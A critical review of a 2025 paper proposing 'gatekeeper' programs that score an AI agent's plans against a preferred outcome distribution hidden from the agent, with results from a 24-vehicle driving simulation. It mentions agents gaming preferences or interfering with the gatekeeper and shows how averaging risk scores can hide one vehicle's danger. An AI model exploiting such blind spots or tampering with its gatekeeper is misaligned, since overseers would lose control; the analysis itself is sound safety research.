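*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) separates the preferences from the agent. People with a stake in the system specify a preferred distribution over outcomes, and a separate program, the gatekeeper, uses it to score the agent's plans. The agent never sees this distribution, which should make the distribution harder to game. People can also change it without the agent having to accept a new goal, as long as the agent can't interfere with the gatekeeper.

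The researchers tested the idea in a driving simulation with 24 vehicles, half of which were background traffic. The other 12 drove in an aggressive style called "Hotshot" unless a gatekeeper switched them to a "Defensive" style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures of ten steps each and calculated the risk. It made the vehicle drive defensively when the risk rose above 2.2, and let it return to the aggressive style when the risk fell below 1.8. They ran each set-up 1,200 times for up to 80 steps.

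When all 12 vehicles had gatekeepers, clearly fewer runs had crashes than with purely aggressive driving. For about the first half of the simulation, the vehicles crashed about as rarely as purely defensive ones while driving faster, but after that they crashed more often. When only four vehicles had gatekeepers, the improvement over aggressive driving was small but measurable.

The paper says its framework accounts for uncertainty about preferences, but the simulation doesn't test this. The researchers assume their preferred distribution is accurate and the gatekeepers can observe everything relevant, so they drop the entropy terms. This leaves risk as a discounted sum of expected losses, as in ordinary reward maximisation. The general formula has a parameter, β, for how strongly outcomes affect the score, but β measures tolerance of losses rather than certainty about preferences, so somebody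 can be certain that collisions are bad and still choose a low β.

The gatekeepers also combine their risk scores, each replacing its own with the average for its neighbourhood. Averaging risk scores corresponds to multiplying preferred distributions, so it produces compromises. It can also hide a danger. If one vehicle has a risk of 4 and three neighbours each have a risk of 1, the average is 1.75, and no gatekeeper intervenes.

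All the gatekeepers in the simulation had the same preferences, so they never had to settle a disagreement about goals. The researchers chose the target speed, the penalty for a collision and the risk threshold. On a real road, passengers in a hurry and people trying to cross would want different values for all three.
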